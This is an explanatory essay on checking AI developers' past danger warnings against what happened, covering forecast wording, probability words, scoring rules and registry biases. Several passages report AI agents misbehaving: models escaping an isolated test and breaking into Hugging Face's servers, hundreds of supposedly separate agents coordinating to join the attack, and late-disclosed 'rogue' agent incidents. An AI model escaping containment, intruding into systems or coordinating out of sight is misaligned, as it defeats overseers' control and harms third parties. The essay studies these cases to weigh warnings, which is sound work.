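# Scoring AI developers' past danger warnings against what happened

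## What developers' danger warnings are and why people check them

A danger warning is a public, dated statement in which a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) says that its models, or models like them, could cause or enable serious harm. Since at least 2019, such companies have warned that people could use their technology for propaganda, fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2026, several of their leaders and staff also warned that AI systems might escape human control. Many of these warnings are now old enough to compare with what happened afterwards. The industry's critics and its leaders both make that comparison often, and they reach very different conclusions.

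The developers covered here are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability currently available, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. A model is the trained program behind products like these. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's 2025 law, SB 53, bases its definition on computing power. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is what the term ordinarily refers to.

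Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, policies that link tests of dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers above a set computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, follow and publish such a framework. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

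A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above "High". A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. A model also reaches it by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal.

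Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other tools such as web search. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats what any library holds gives a would-be attacker very little, even if its answers look alarming. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this idea without using the word in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that certain steps in using biology to do harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply it.

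### Four forms of warning

A forecast with a date is the easiest kind to check, and Amodei's testimony contains one. He said the systems of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that later systems could fill in all the missing steps unless developers and governments put suitable guardrails in place. That period ended in July 2026, so the forecast can now be checked. Checking it still takes some work because "substantial" is not a numerical probability and the warning is conditional, applying only if suitable guardrails were not put in place.

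Amodei made another dated forecast on September 12, 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his worry that within "6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (An agent is a model that acts on computer systems with little supervision.) He wrote that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. His window runs from March to September 2027, but he expressed only a worry about what a swarm "could be capable of" and gave no odds.

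A danger warning without a date is only a claim that something could happen. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". It is hard to see what would count against this warning, since a year without a serious attack would not disprove it and a single bad attack would look like confirmation.

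Sometimes a company warns mainly through what it does. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that, because of concerns about malicious uses, "we are not releasing the trained model", and it released a much smaller version instead. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Mythos Preview. It kept the model from general release and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. A precaution like this sets no date by which the danger should appear, so a checker has to examine the reasoning behind it.

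The newest form of warning is a declaration that a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that after several days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later it released the model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level". Neither statement is a forecast of harm, and the two have to be checked differently. A company can truthfully say that it cannot rule out a level just because it has not tested enough, whereas a claim that a model has reached a level is about present ability, which outside testers with access can compare with the published definition.

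One announcement often mixes these forms. The Project Glasswing announcement combined a claim about Mythos Preview's existing abilities, a statement about what consequences could follow, and a decision to withhold the model. The claim about abilities might prove true even if the feared consequences never happen, and a checker who marks the whole announcement right or wrong would miss that difference.

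### Why people check the record

Outsiders usually cannot test a warning when they hear it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead, so they often warn about progress that the public and government cannot see. Outsiders have to take much of a warning on trust, and one of the few things they can check is how earlier warnings turned out.

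Much now depends on that trust, including legislation. At the July 2023 hearing, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, a senator cited the witnesses' timeline of about two years to the worst biological dangers as a reason for Congress to act. Three years later Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He then used Mythos Preview to argue for much stronger measures: compulsory testing by qualified third parties, and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. His evidence was partly a demonstrated ability and partly a forecast that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones. Forecasts that overstate the danger also overstate the case for laws based on them, but if the forecasts are accurate, waiting for proof could allow serious harm.

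Danger warnings can spread quickly. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios reports that by the next afternoon, politicians from both parties, including the Democratic senator Chris Murphy and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, were calling the danger serious, and Cruz said that guardrails were needed.

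Amodei's essay about the swarm followed on September 12 and called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, largely agreed within hours. Both men promised to give independent safety evaluators the kind of access that employees have. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes this as the revival of a debate that goes back to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. The story says no one knows how reasonable the fear of a cataclysm is in 2026.

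Warnings also affect releases and money. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that after the April announcement German banks consulted the authorities about the risks and the Bank of England said that AI risk testing had intensified. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, goes further, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking towards trillion-dollar share offerings and that a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work.

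Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of 1953. Faced with evidence of harm, the cigarette makers asked for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future risks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because cigarette makers played down their product's dangers while AI companies talk theirs up, which tends to invite regulation. Axios describes AI labs as afraid that both parties will rush to slow or stop AI. Companies therefore have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate dangers, so incentives alone cannot settle whether a given warning was inflated, which is a good reason to check it against what happened.

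People who have checked the warnings and found them unconvincing tend to start with GPT-2, which OpenAI later released in full. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, made this criticism in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, after Anthropic put a version of Mythos on general sale two months after withholding it. He notes that Amodei and other future Anthropic staff co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, and he sums up seven years as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He adds that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April warning.

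The events did happen in that order, but they also fit another explanation. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, but that it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same reason for the later Claude Fable models, which the company developed to offer Mythos-level ability more widely. A release with safeguards is consistent with the April plan, so it does not show that the April warning was false. Still, two months is quick, and it is fair to ask whether the safeguards were good enough.

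The campaign writer Ioan Marc Jones goes further than Marcus. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on October 8, 2026, Jones (2026) lists the industry's alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass." But in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models, during a cybersecurity test, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Franzen reports the findings of METR, an independent evaluator: about 1,200 agents that should have been separate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. No catastrophe resulted, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but it was still a loss of control, on a far smaller scale than people warn of.

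Jones also worries that constant alarms leave citizens unsure what to believe. Amodei (2026) raises a similar concern in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he blames sensationalist voices in 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash that was bound to come. Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings should be judged on evidence from other fields as well as this one.

### Three questions that people run together

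Much of the disagreement over these warnings comes from treating three questions as one: whether the forecast came true, whether the precaution was reasonable, and whether the speaker believed the warning. Marcus inferred motive from outcome, concluding that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle" because the world has not ended. Coxon inferred danger from belief. He told readers not to underestimate the technology, citing as support that the people building it "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone.

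Checking whether a forecast came true means comparing its wording with events, and a single prediction can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Fortune (2026) judged Amodei largely accurate about when certain AI abilities would arrive and less reliable about their effects on the world. It cites his statement in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. That turned out to be largely true inside Anthropic, which is a much narrower claim than one about software in general.

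Whether a precaution was reasonable depends on what the developer could have known when taking it. The evidence on Mythos Preview in April 2026 was mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time. No model had managed such tasks before April 2025. But the institute had tested it against systems with almost no defences, which Martin likened to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said that a large fraction of his colleagues thought the model "pretty much what was expected". Someone could accept all of this and still think it sensible to let defenders have access first. Marcus came close to that position at the time. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited the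 company with "admirable restraint" but left open whether the model was as frightening as it sounded.

Whether a speaker's past warnings came true is weak evidence of whether the speaker was sincere. An honest forecaster can be wrong, and someone who issues a warning to sell a product can be right. Serazio points out that a warning may be both sincere and good advertising. A long run of errors in the direction that suits the warner should raise some suspicion, but an honest pessimist would make the same errors. In his April essay, Marcus passes on a friend's remark that real concern and marketing cannot be disentangled. The friend used this to argue for government oversight, and that argument does not depend on knowing anyone's motives.

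Asking why people who fear the technology keep building it also does little to show whether they believe their warnings. Amodei addressed that question in 2023, answering that the benefits would be profound, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI. Someone who sincerely feared AI could give this answer, but so could a company with a product to sell. Better evidence of belief would come from private forecasts, internal messages, or choices that required the speaker to give something up. Coxon's resignation was such a choice, but it provides little evidence about the beliefs of the executives he left behind.

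## Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked

To decide whether a warning came true, we first have to know what the speaker claimed, and danger warnings often leave that unclear. Executives write them for senators, customers and newspaper readers, and a warning can move those audiences without giving a date or a probability.

The checker first copies the exact words from the primary source, because headline writers and summarisers drop hedges and move deadlines, sometimes in ways that reverse the verdict. The checker also records the speaker, the date and the audience. The speaker matters because a researcher's personal estimate is not a company forecast, and the date matters because deadlines such as "within two years" are counted from it. The audience matters because a company that tells legislators a problem is urgent is usually also asking for a law.

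Next, the checker looks in the sentence for an event, a condition, a deadline and a stated likelihood. Amodei's 2023 forecast to the Senate has all four. He said there was a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI systems would fill in every missing step towards biological harm in two to three years. Many warnings lack at least one of these parts.

Before looking at outcomes, the checker writes down what would count as the warning coming true and whose evidence will decide it. Researchers who test AI systems at forecasting already work this way. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for such tests, gives each question an exact event, the source that measures it and the date when it will be settled. A forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero "however sound the reasoning".

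Old warnings are harder to turn into checkable claims because the checker usually knows what happened and may unintentionally pick the definition that gives the expected answer. Taking definitions from what the speaker wrote at the time and scoring every reasonable reading reduces this hindsight bias but does not eliminate it.

### The clairvoyant test

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, describes a "clarity test" in his 1988 article *Decision Analysis*, meant to make sure "we know what we are talking about". Imagine a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but won't interpret anything for you. A claim passes the test if the clairvoyant can answer yes or no without asking what you meant.

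Suppose a developer warned that "AI will enable a severe cyberattack by the end of 2027." Even someone who could see the future would need to know how much damage is severe, and whether AI "enabled" an attack if the attacker used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in one email. A checkable version might read: "By December 31, 2027, a cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion of damage, and a government investigation will conclude that the attackers used an AI model to find or exploit the flaw." This claim is clearer but narrower than the original. An attack that caused $900 million of damage would not count, though most people would say the warning had come close, so the checker should keep the original wording beside the rewritten claim.

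Howard's *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)* discusses the clairvoyant's inability to provide probabilities. Someone who can see whether an attack happens has no use for odds, and so cannot answer "Is there a serious risk of an attack?" The likelihood therefore has to be removed from the claim and treated separately.

Describing an event vaguely may change how people read the probability attached to it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied how people read reports by the panel (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Readers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a vague event, the "most extreme" hot and cold nights, than when it described a precise one, a 4-metre rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness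 may not be the whole explanation. The researchers advised report writers to define an event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it.

### How much readers differ over probability words

The best-known case of people reading different odds into the same phrase comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the government's estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the estimators had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest answer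 was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Kent responded with a table that set "almost certain" at 93 percent, give or take about 6; "probable" at 75 percent, give or take 12; and "probably not" at 30 percent, give or take 10. He also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he listed "could", "may" and "might" as equivalents. By that rule, Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the fallout from Mythos-class abilities "could be severe" contains no odds to score. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and his scheme did not prevail.

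A survey soon showed that some words have a fairly stable meaning. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90 percent of analysts giving a probability close to 75 percent. "Serious possibility" did not, since only 49 percent came within ten points of the most common answer, 60 percent, and the significant range ran from 25 to 95 percent.

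Wark also asked what "next few years" means. Nearly everyone was willing to define it, but their answers split between two to three, two to four and two to five years. A warning from January 2026 has both problems. Axios quotes Amodei as writing that over "a few years of time" he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties potentially in the millions. By Wark's figures, the deadline could fall anywhere from January 2029 to January 2031.

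Larger and newer samples show the same spread. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports a quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", even though British officials define it as a 40 to 50 percent chance. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a synthesis of 20 earlier studies in which readers split into two groups over "possible", one placing it near 0 percent and the other near 50. Official scales also differ, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60 to 90 percent for NATO and 66 to 100 percent for the IPCC.

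The IPCC research is the most useful here because the IPCC published definitions of its terms and readers still misread them. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90 percent. In the 2009 experiment, with 223 volunteers in Illinois, a quarter of readers took it to mean less than 70 percent. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" (officially below 10 percent) was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a follow-up with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. If a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", many listeners may think the chance is about one in three.

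Readers interpret a probability phrase more accurately when the numbers appear next to it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. With words alone, the range readers had in mind overlapped the official range by 32 percent on average, and this rose to 66 percent when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions did little, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it. So a developer who wants an audience to understand a probability, or a checker to score it, should state the number in the sentence that gives the warning.

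### Putting a range on "substantial"

When a warning uses a word such as "likely" instead of a number, the checker can assign the word a range of probabilities. Wintle and colleagues built ranges for seven such phrases by asking people to give a number for each one. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases at the number that was equally likely to belong to either.

The nearest evidence for "substantial" is weaker. Wark asked about a "substantial portion", and the most common answer was 20 to 50 percent, but 36 percent of respondents rejected giving it a figure. The question was also about a portion rather than a risk. Wintle and colleagues point out that severe consequences change how people read probability words, and most people would call a 5 percent chance of a plane crash a substantial risk. For warnings of mass casualties, a range of 5 to 50 percent seems fairer than 20 to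 50, though the lower end is a judgement the checker should state openly.

The score then becomes a range too. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A "substantial risk" of 5 to 50 percent scores between 0.0025 and 0.25 if the event does not happen and between 0.25 and 0.90 if it does. A checker should trust only conclusions that hold at both ends of the range, and sometimes none do. If "serious possibility" means 20 to 80 percent, as it did to Kent's colleagues, the score runs from 0.04 to 0.64 whether or not the event happens, so the phrase cannot count for or against the person who used it.

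### When the condition fails

Many warnings apply only if something else happens, most often if nobody adds safeguards. Suppose a company warns that its next model will help novices make a weapon unless the company adds filters. If it adds them and no weapon appears, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was true. A checker can leave the claim unscored, score a proxy for it, or estimate what would have happened without the filters, but each option has drawbacks.

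Voiding a warning means leaving it unscored, like a bet that both sides call off. This is simple and requires no guesswork. But it excludes every warning that led people to prevent the event it forecast, and those may be the most useful ones. It also gives speakers an easy excuse for failed warnings, because some safeguard nearly always exists. The checker therefore has to decide beforehand how much protection is enough to void a warning.

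A proxy is a related claim that does not depend on the warning's condition, such as that the model could do the dangerous task in tests with its safeguards switched off. Evidence for such claims often exists, but it does not show that the ability would lead to harm, which critics of the warnings tend to dispute most. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute showed that Mythos Preview could attack systems with almost no defences. People could accept that result and still disagree about what the model would do to a well-defended bank.

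Testing the original warning requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguards. Sometimes there is a natural comparison, such as a rival model of similar ability released with weaker protection. Usually there isn't, and people who disagreed about the warning will disagree about the estimate for the same reasons. Events alone can't settle that disagreement. The most defensible practice is to void the literal claim, give the proxy a separate verdict, and present any counterfactual estimate as a range of probabilities, never as a verdict.

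### Outcome levels and verdicts

People who argue over a warning often mean different things by "it happened". One means a laboratory test and the other a disaster. Five outcome levels separate these meanings.

| Outcome level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| Ability shown in tests | A model performs the dangerous task, or a large part of it, under test conditions |
| Measured uplift | In a controlled comparison, people do the task better with the model than with other tools such as web search |
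| Attempted misuse | Someone tries to use a model for the harmful purpose in the real world, with or without success |
| Harm done | People lose money, data, health or lives, and evidence ties a model to the loss |
| Harm on the scale warned of | The damage reaches the size that the speaker named or plainly implied |

Events don't have to reach these levels in order. Criminals can try to misuse a model before any researcher has measured whether it helps them. Warnings about loss of control also fit the levels poorly, because they need not involve a human misuser. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. That break-in belongs under harm done, though it was far smaller than the catastrophes people fear.

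The verdict compares the level that events reached with the one the claim required:

- Borne out: the event happened by the deadline, at the level claimed.
- Partly borne out: some of it happened, or it happened late or at a lower level.
- Not borne out: the deadline passed, any condition held, and the event did not happen.
- Not yet due: the deadline is still ahead and the event has not happened.
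- Cannot be scored: the claim has no deadline, its condition failed, or no fair rewriting gets it past the clairvoyant.

A verdict describes the event, not the forecaster's skill. Someone who gave a 20 percent chance to an attack that never came may have judged the odds well. Checking this requires Brier scores over many forecasts, or Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under another. A warning that cannot be scored still has an outcome level, which is often the more informative thing to report.

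### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on October 31, 2024, days before the US presidential election. In the opening paragraph, the company wrote, "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months," and added, "The window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast."

Anthropic is addressing governments, mainly in the United States, and the eighteen months it gives them to act end on April 30, 2026. The passage states no likelihood and no dated event, so on its face it is advice. But a deadline for action implies a forecast about what happens after it. The rest of the post partly supports reading the passage as a forecast. Anthropic recalled warning about a year earlier that frontier models "might pose real risks" within two to three years in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear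 weapons, and it judged those risks substantially closer. But it also wrote that "we don't know exactly when the real dangers will arrive".

Read purely as advice, the claim is that governments should act by April 30, 2026. This reading cannot be scored, because the clairvoyant could report whether governments acted but not whether they should have. The record on action was mixed. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which covered much of transparency, the first item on Anthropic's list. According to GZERO Media, the White House had published a framework on March 20 that aimed largely to give American companies free rein.

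A stronger reading is that frontier models would pose real risks in the fields Anthropic named by about the end of April 2026. As a baseline, the post said that in October 2024 the uplift from a frontier model over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview three weeks before the deadline, and the software flaws the model had found put cybersecurity at the level of ability shown in tests. Biology was less clear, and in June Amodei still described its risks as ones that might soon follow. The claim is partly borne out if "real risks" means dangerous ability, a definition that is easy to favour once one knows about Mythos. A checker who required catastrophic harm would judge it not borne out.

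On the most literal reading, the window meant that after April 2026 it would be too late for prevention, though Anthropic never wrote that the window would be shut by month eighteen. If the thing to be prevented was the dangerous ability itself, Mythos Preview did arrive before any federal law to govern it, and the claim becomes almost the same as the one about danger arriving. If it was serious harm, which is the more natural sense of "risk prevention", the claim was not borne out. No AI catastrophe had occurred, so governments could still act before one. Anthropic evidently thought so too. In June, nineteen months after the post, it proposed new federal powers on the grounds that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", and Free Press Journal summarised Amodei's accompanying essay as saying that the window to act was narrowing rapidly.

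The technology site ZDNET headlined its story "Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe if governments don't regulate in 18 months". The post does discuss catastrophic risks, but the headline turns its advice into a forecast of catastrophe if governments don't act. That forecast cannot be scored because it has a deadline for regulation but no date for the catastrophe, and because some states did regulate, so its condition was only partly met.

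A summary of a video about the post, titled *Anthropic's Chilling 18-Month Warning* and subtitled "AI Apocalypse in 18 Months", went further and applied the deadline to the disaster itself. This claim passes the clairvoyant test more easily than any of the others, and by April 30, 2026 it had plainly not come true. Anthropic never made it, so anyone who counts the post as a failed prophecy of doom is scoring the summary's claim instead. Defending the post as mere advice also means giving up its partial credit for Mythos.

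## Compiling a dated list of warnings and the biases in it

Whether one warning came true is weak evidence about a developer's record. To find out how often a company's warnings come true, a checker needs a list of them, and the choice of which warnings to include can affect the result as much as the events themselves. A critic who lists the warnings everyone remembers will get a different list from someone who reads everything the company published. A registry is a list compiled under written rules, so that anyone else applying them would get roughly the same entries.

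### Where to look and what to record

The compiler first decides which developers, dates and kinds of document to cover. Company posts carry the big announcements. System cards, the test reports that developers publish alongside new models, contain many smaller warnings that journalists never pick up. Official transcripts preserve the wording of testimony to legislatures. People tend to speak less carefully in interviews, and newspapers often print only a fragment, so the compiler should find the recording. Securities filings, which companies make when they sell shares to the public, are weak evidence that anyone at the company expects the events they warn about, because lawyers list almost every conceivable risk, since leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit.

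The compiler also logs the documents that contained no warning. Without that log, nobody can tell whether a company stayed silent or the compiler didn't check.

The sample entry below is for ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI assistant that carries out tasks on its own computer. The wording comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | The full sentence from the card, in which OpenAI writes "we do not have definitive evidence" of the event below |
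| Speaker and audience | OpenAI as a company, to the general public at launch |
| Source | Link, archived copy, time of capture |
| Event | The model gives a novice meaningful help towards severe biological harm |
| Condition, deadline, likelihood | None stated |
| Form | Declaration about a capability threshold, which OpenAI treated as met, as a precaution |
| Repeats and revisions | Dates of later statements, with a link to a new entry if the claim changed |
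| Outcome | Level reached, date the evidence became public, who supplied it |
| Verdicts | Coder A, coder B, agreed verdict |

The last two rows stay empty until the compiler has settled the others, to limit hindsight bias.

Archived copies matter because companies edit their pages. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on April 23, 2026 and amended it the next day to add information about safeguards. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, which tracks that document, has the details a registry needs: a link to the original, an archived copy, the time of capture and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Copies can also be incomplete. The plain-text version of OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, may lack footnotes and tables, and a second editor had not yet checked its subject tags. A site that tracks Australian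 agencies' statements on their use of AI is a better model for documents that keep changing. Its page for the Department of Health and Aged Care stores the text, lists each revision and shows what changed.

When a speaker revises a claim, the new version gets its own entry and the old one stays open. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a ledger of forecasts by three well-known writers on AI, instead puts both versions in one entry. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take people about 24 hours. In March she raised the figure to more than 100 hours, and the ledger lists both numbers under the revised figure. If AI reached 60-hour tasks by the end of the year, the January forecast would be too low and the March one too high, and a single verdict could not record both errors. Separate entries also stop a company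 from lowering a warning after the fact and getting credit for the new version.

### Inclusion rules and a second coder

The rules for what a scorecard includes can skew its list. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) leaves out private communications, and records vague predictions without scoring them. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes a claim only if a named, notable person made it, its deadline has passed and someone has published a later assessment of it. That last requirement favours famous claims, since few people assess obscure ones. A registry of danger warnings should include vague statements and label them as impossible to score, so that readers can see what share of a company's warnings nobody can check.

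The compiler has to set the rules before reading the warnings. In December 2024 the forecasting group Sage set questions about the end of 2025, four of them about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, the organisers resolved the questions themselves, so no forecaster could interpret a question in their own favour afterwards.

Two people then code each statement independently, because even a careful grader working alone makes choices that decide the result. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The grader concedes that one of his claims remains true if it means only that the most advanced AI is proprietary. The grader used a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it. A second coder could reasonably have chosen the narrow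 reading, and comparing the two coders' answers would have revealed the disagreement.

Raw agreement between coders overstates how clear the rules are, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose each coder accepts 20 of 100 statements as danger warnings, 14 of them the same. They agree on 14 acceptances and 74 rejections, or 88 percent. They would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.32, or about 0.63. That is tolerable for a first attempt, but the coders should discuss the 12 disputed statements and tighten the rules. If they still disagree about a verdict, the registry should show both verdicts.

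### How selection changes the score

People remember spectacular failures and forget warnings that came true quietly. Keenable's page is an extreme case because it collects only failures. It lists 44 statements that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025, all with deadlines that had passed by August 28, 2026. Its hit rate is therefore zero by construction, and it doesn't show how often the same people were right. Keenable acknowledges this and describes the list as not exhaustive, but using it as a sample of forecasts would lower any score.

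It also has no category for a forecast that was partly right. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code. Keenable lists this as a failure, citing estimates of 25 to 30 percent at major companies, but Fortune judged it largely true inside Anthropic. Keenable gives the deadline as three to six months and Fortune gives it as six to nine, a difference that can be settled only by checking the original remark.

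Headlines cause a similar problem. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI described its safeguards as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence of the dangerous ability, but the headline of Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, presented that ability as proven. The summary under the headline was closer to the card because it described the model as able to "potentially help novices". A registry built from headlines makes developers look more certain than they were, so their warnings are scored as wrong more often and get too much credit when they are right.

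Counting repeated warnings separately can raise or lower a score. Suppose a speaker made ten separate warnings and five came true, a hit rate of 50 percent. If the speaker had made one of the failed warnings ten times in total and the compiler counted every repeat, the rate would fall to 5 in 19, or 26 percent. If the repeated warning were one that came true, the rate would rise to 14 in 19, or 74 percent. Keenable keeps separate rows for statements that differ in wording or deadline. The wording rule lets in too many repeats, because executives rarely phrase a warning the same way twice. A statement should get a new entry only if it changes the event, condition, deadline or likelihood, and a repeat should be added to the existing entry as another date.

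Lists of warnings include more statements from bold speakers than from cautious ones. Elon Musk made six of the 44 statements in Keenable's list. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) set out to grade the "boldest" claims of late 2025, after giving the previous batch an average of 2.7 out of 10. Low scores are expected when a list picks the boldest claims, and they are weak evidence of how accurate the industry's typical forecast is. Sampling by document avoids this bias, because a compiler who reads every system card from a developer over three years will record the dull warnings along with the dramatic ones.

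Leaving unresolved claims out of a hit rate usually raises it. The AI Prophecy Index divides confirmed claims by confirmed plus incorrect ones, and only 13 of its 56 predictions are listed under 2026 or earlier. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be confirmed early, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. If three of ten such forecasts have come true by 2026, the hit rate is 100 percent, even if the other seven later fail. The index has already confirmed a forecast that yearly AI investment would reach $1 trillion by about 2027. It leaves open a forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive by roughly the same year, though it notes that this is no longer the median expert view. The *AI 2027 Tracker* has a related problem, because its figure of 51 percent includes claims that are only "on track". The remedy is to score claims only after their deadlines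 pass, including those that come true early.

The evidence about outcomes often comes from the developer itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on the page where OpenAI lists misbehaviour by its agents. Most happened in May or June 2026, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. A scorer who stopped collecting evidence on June 30 would have missed most of them, and might have called warnings about uncontrolled agents exaggerated.

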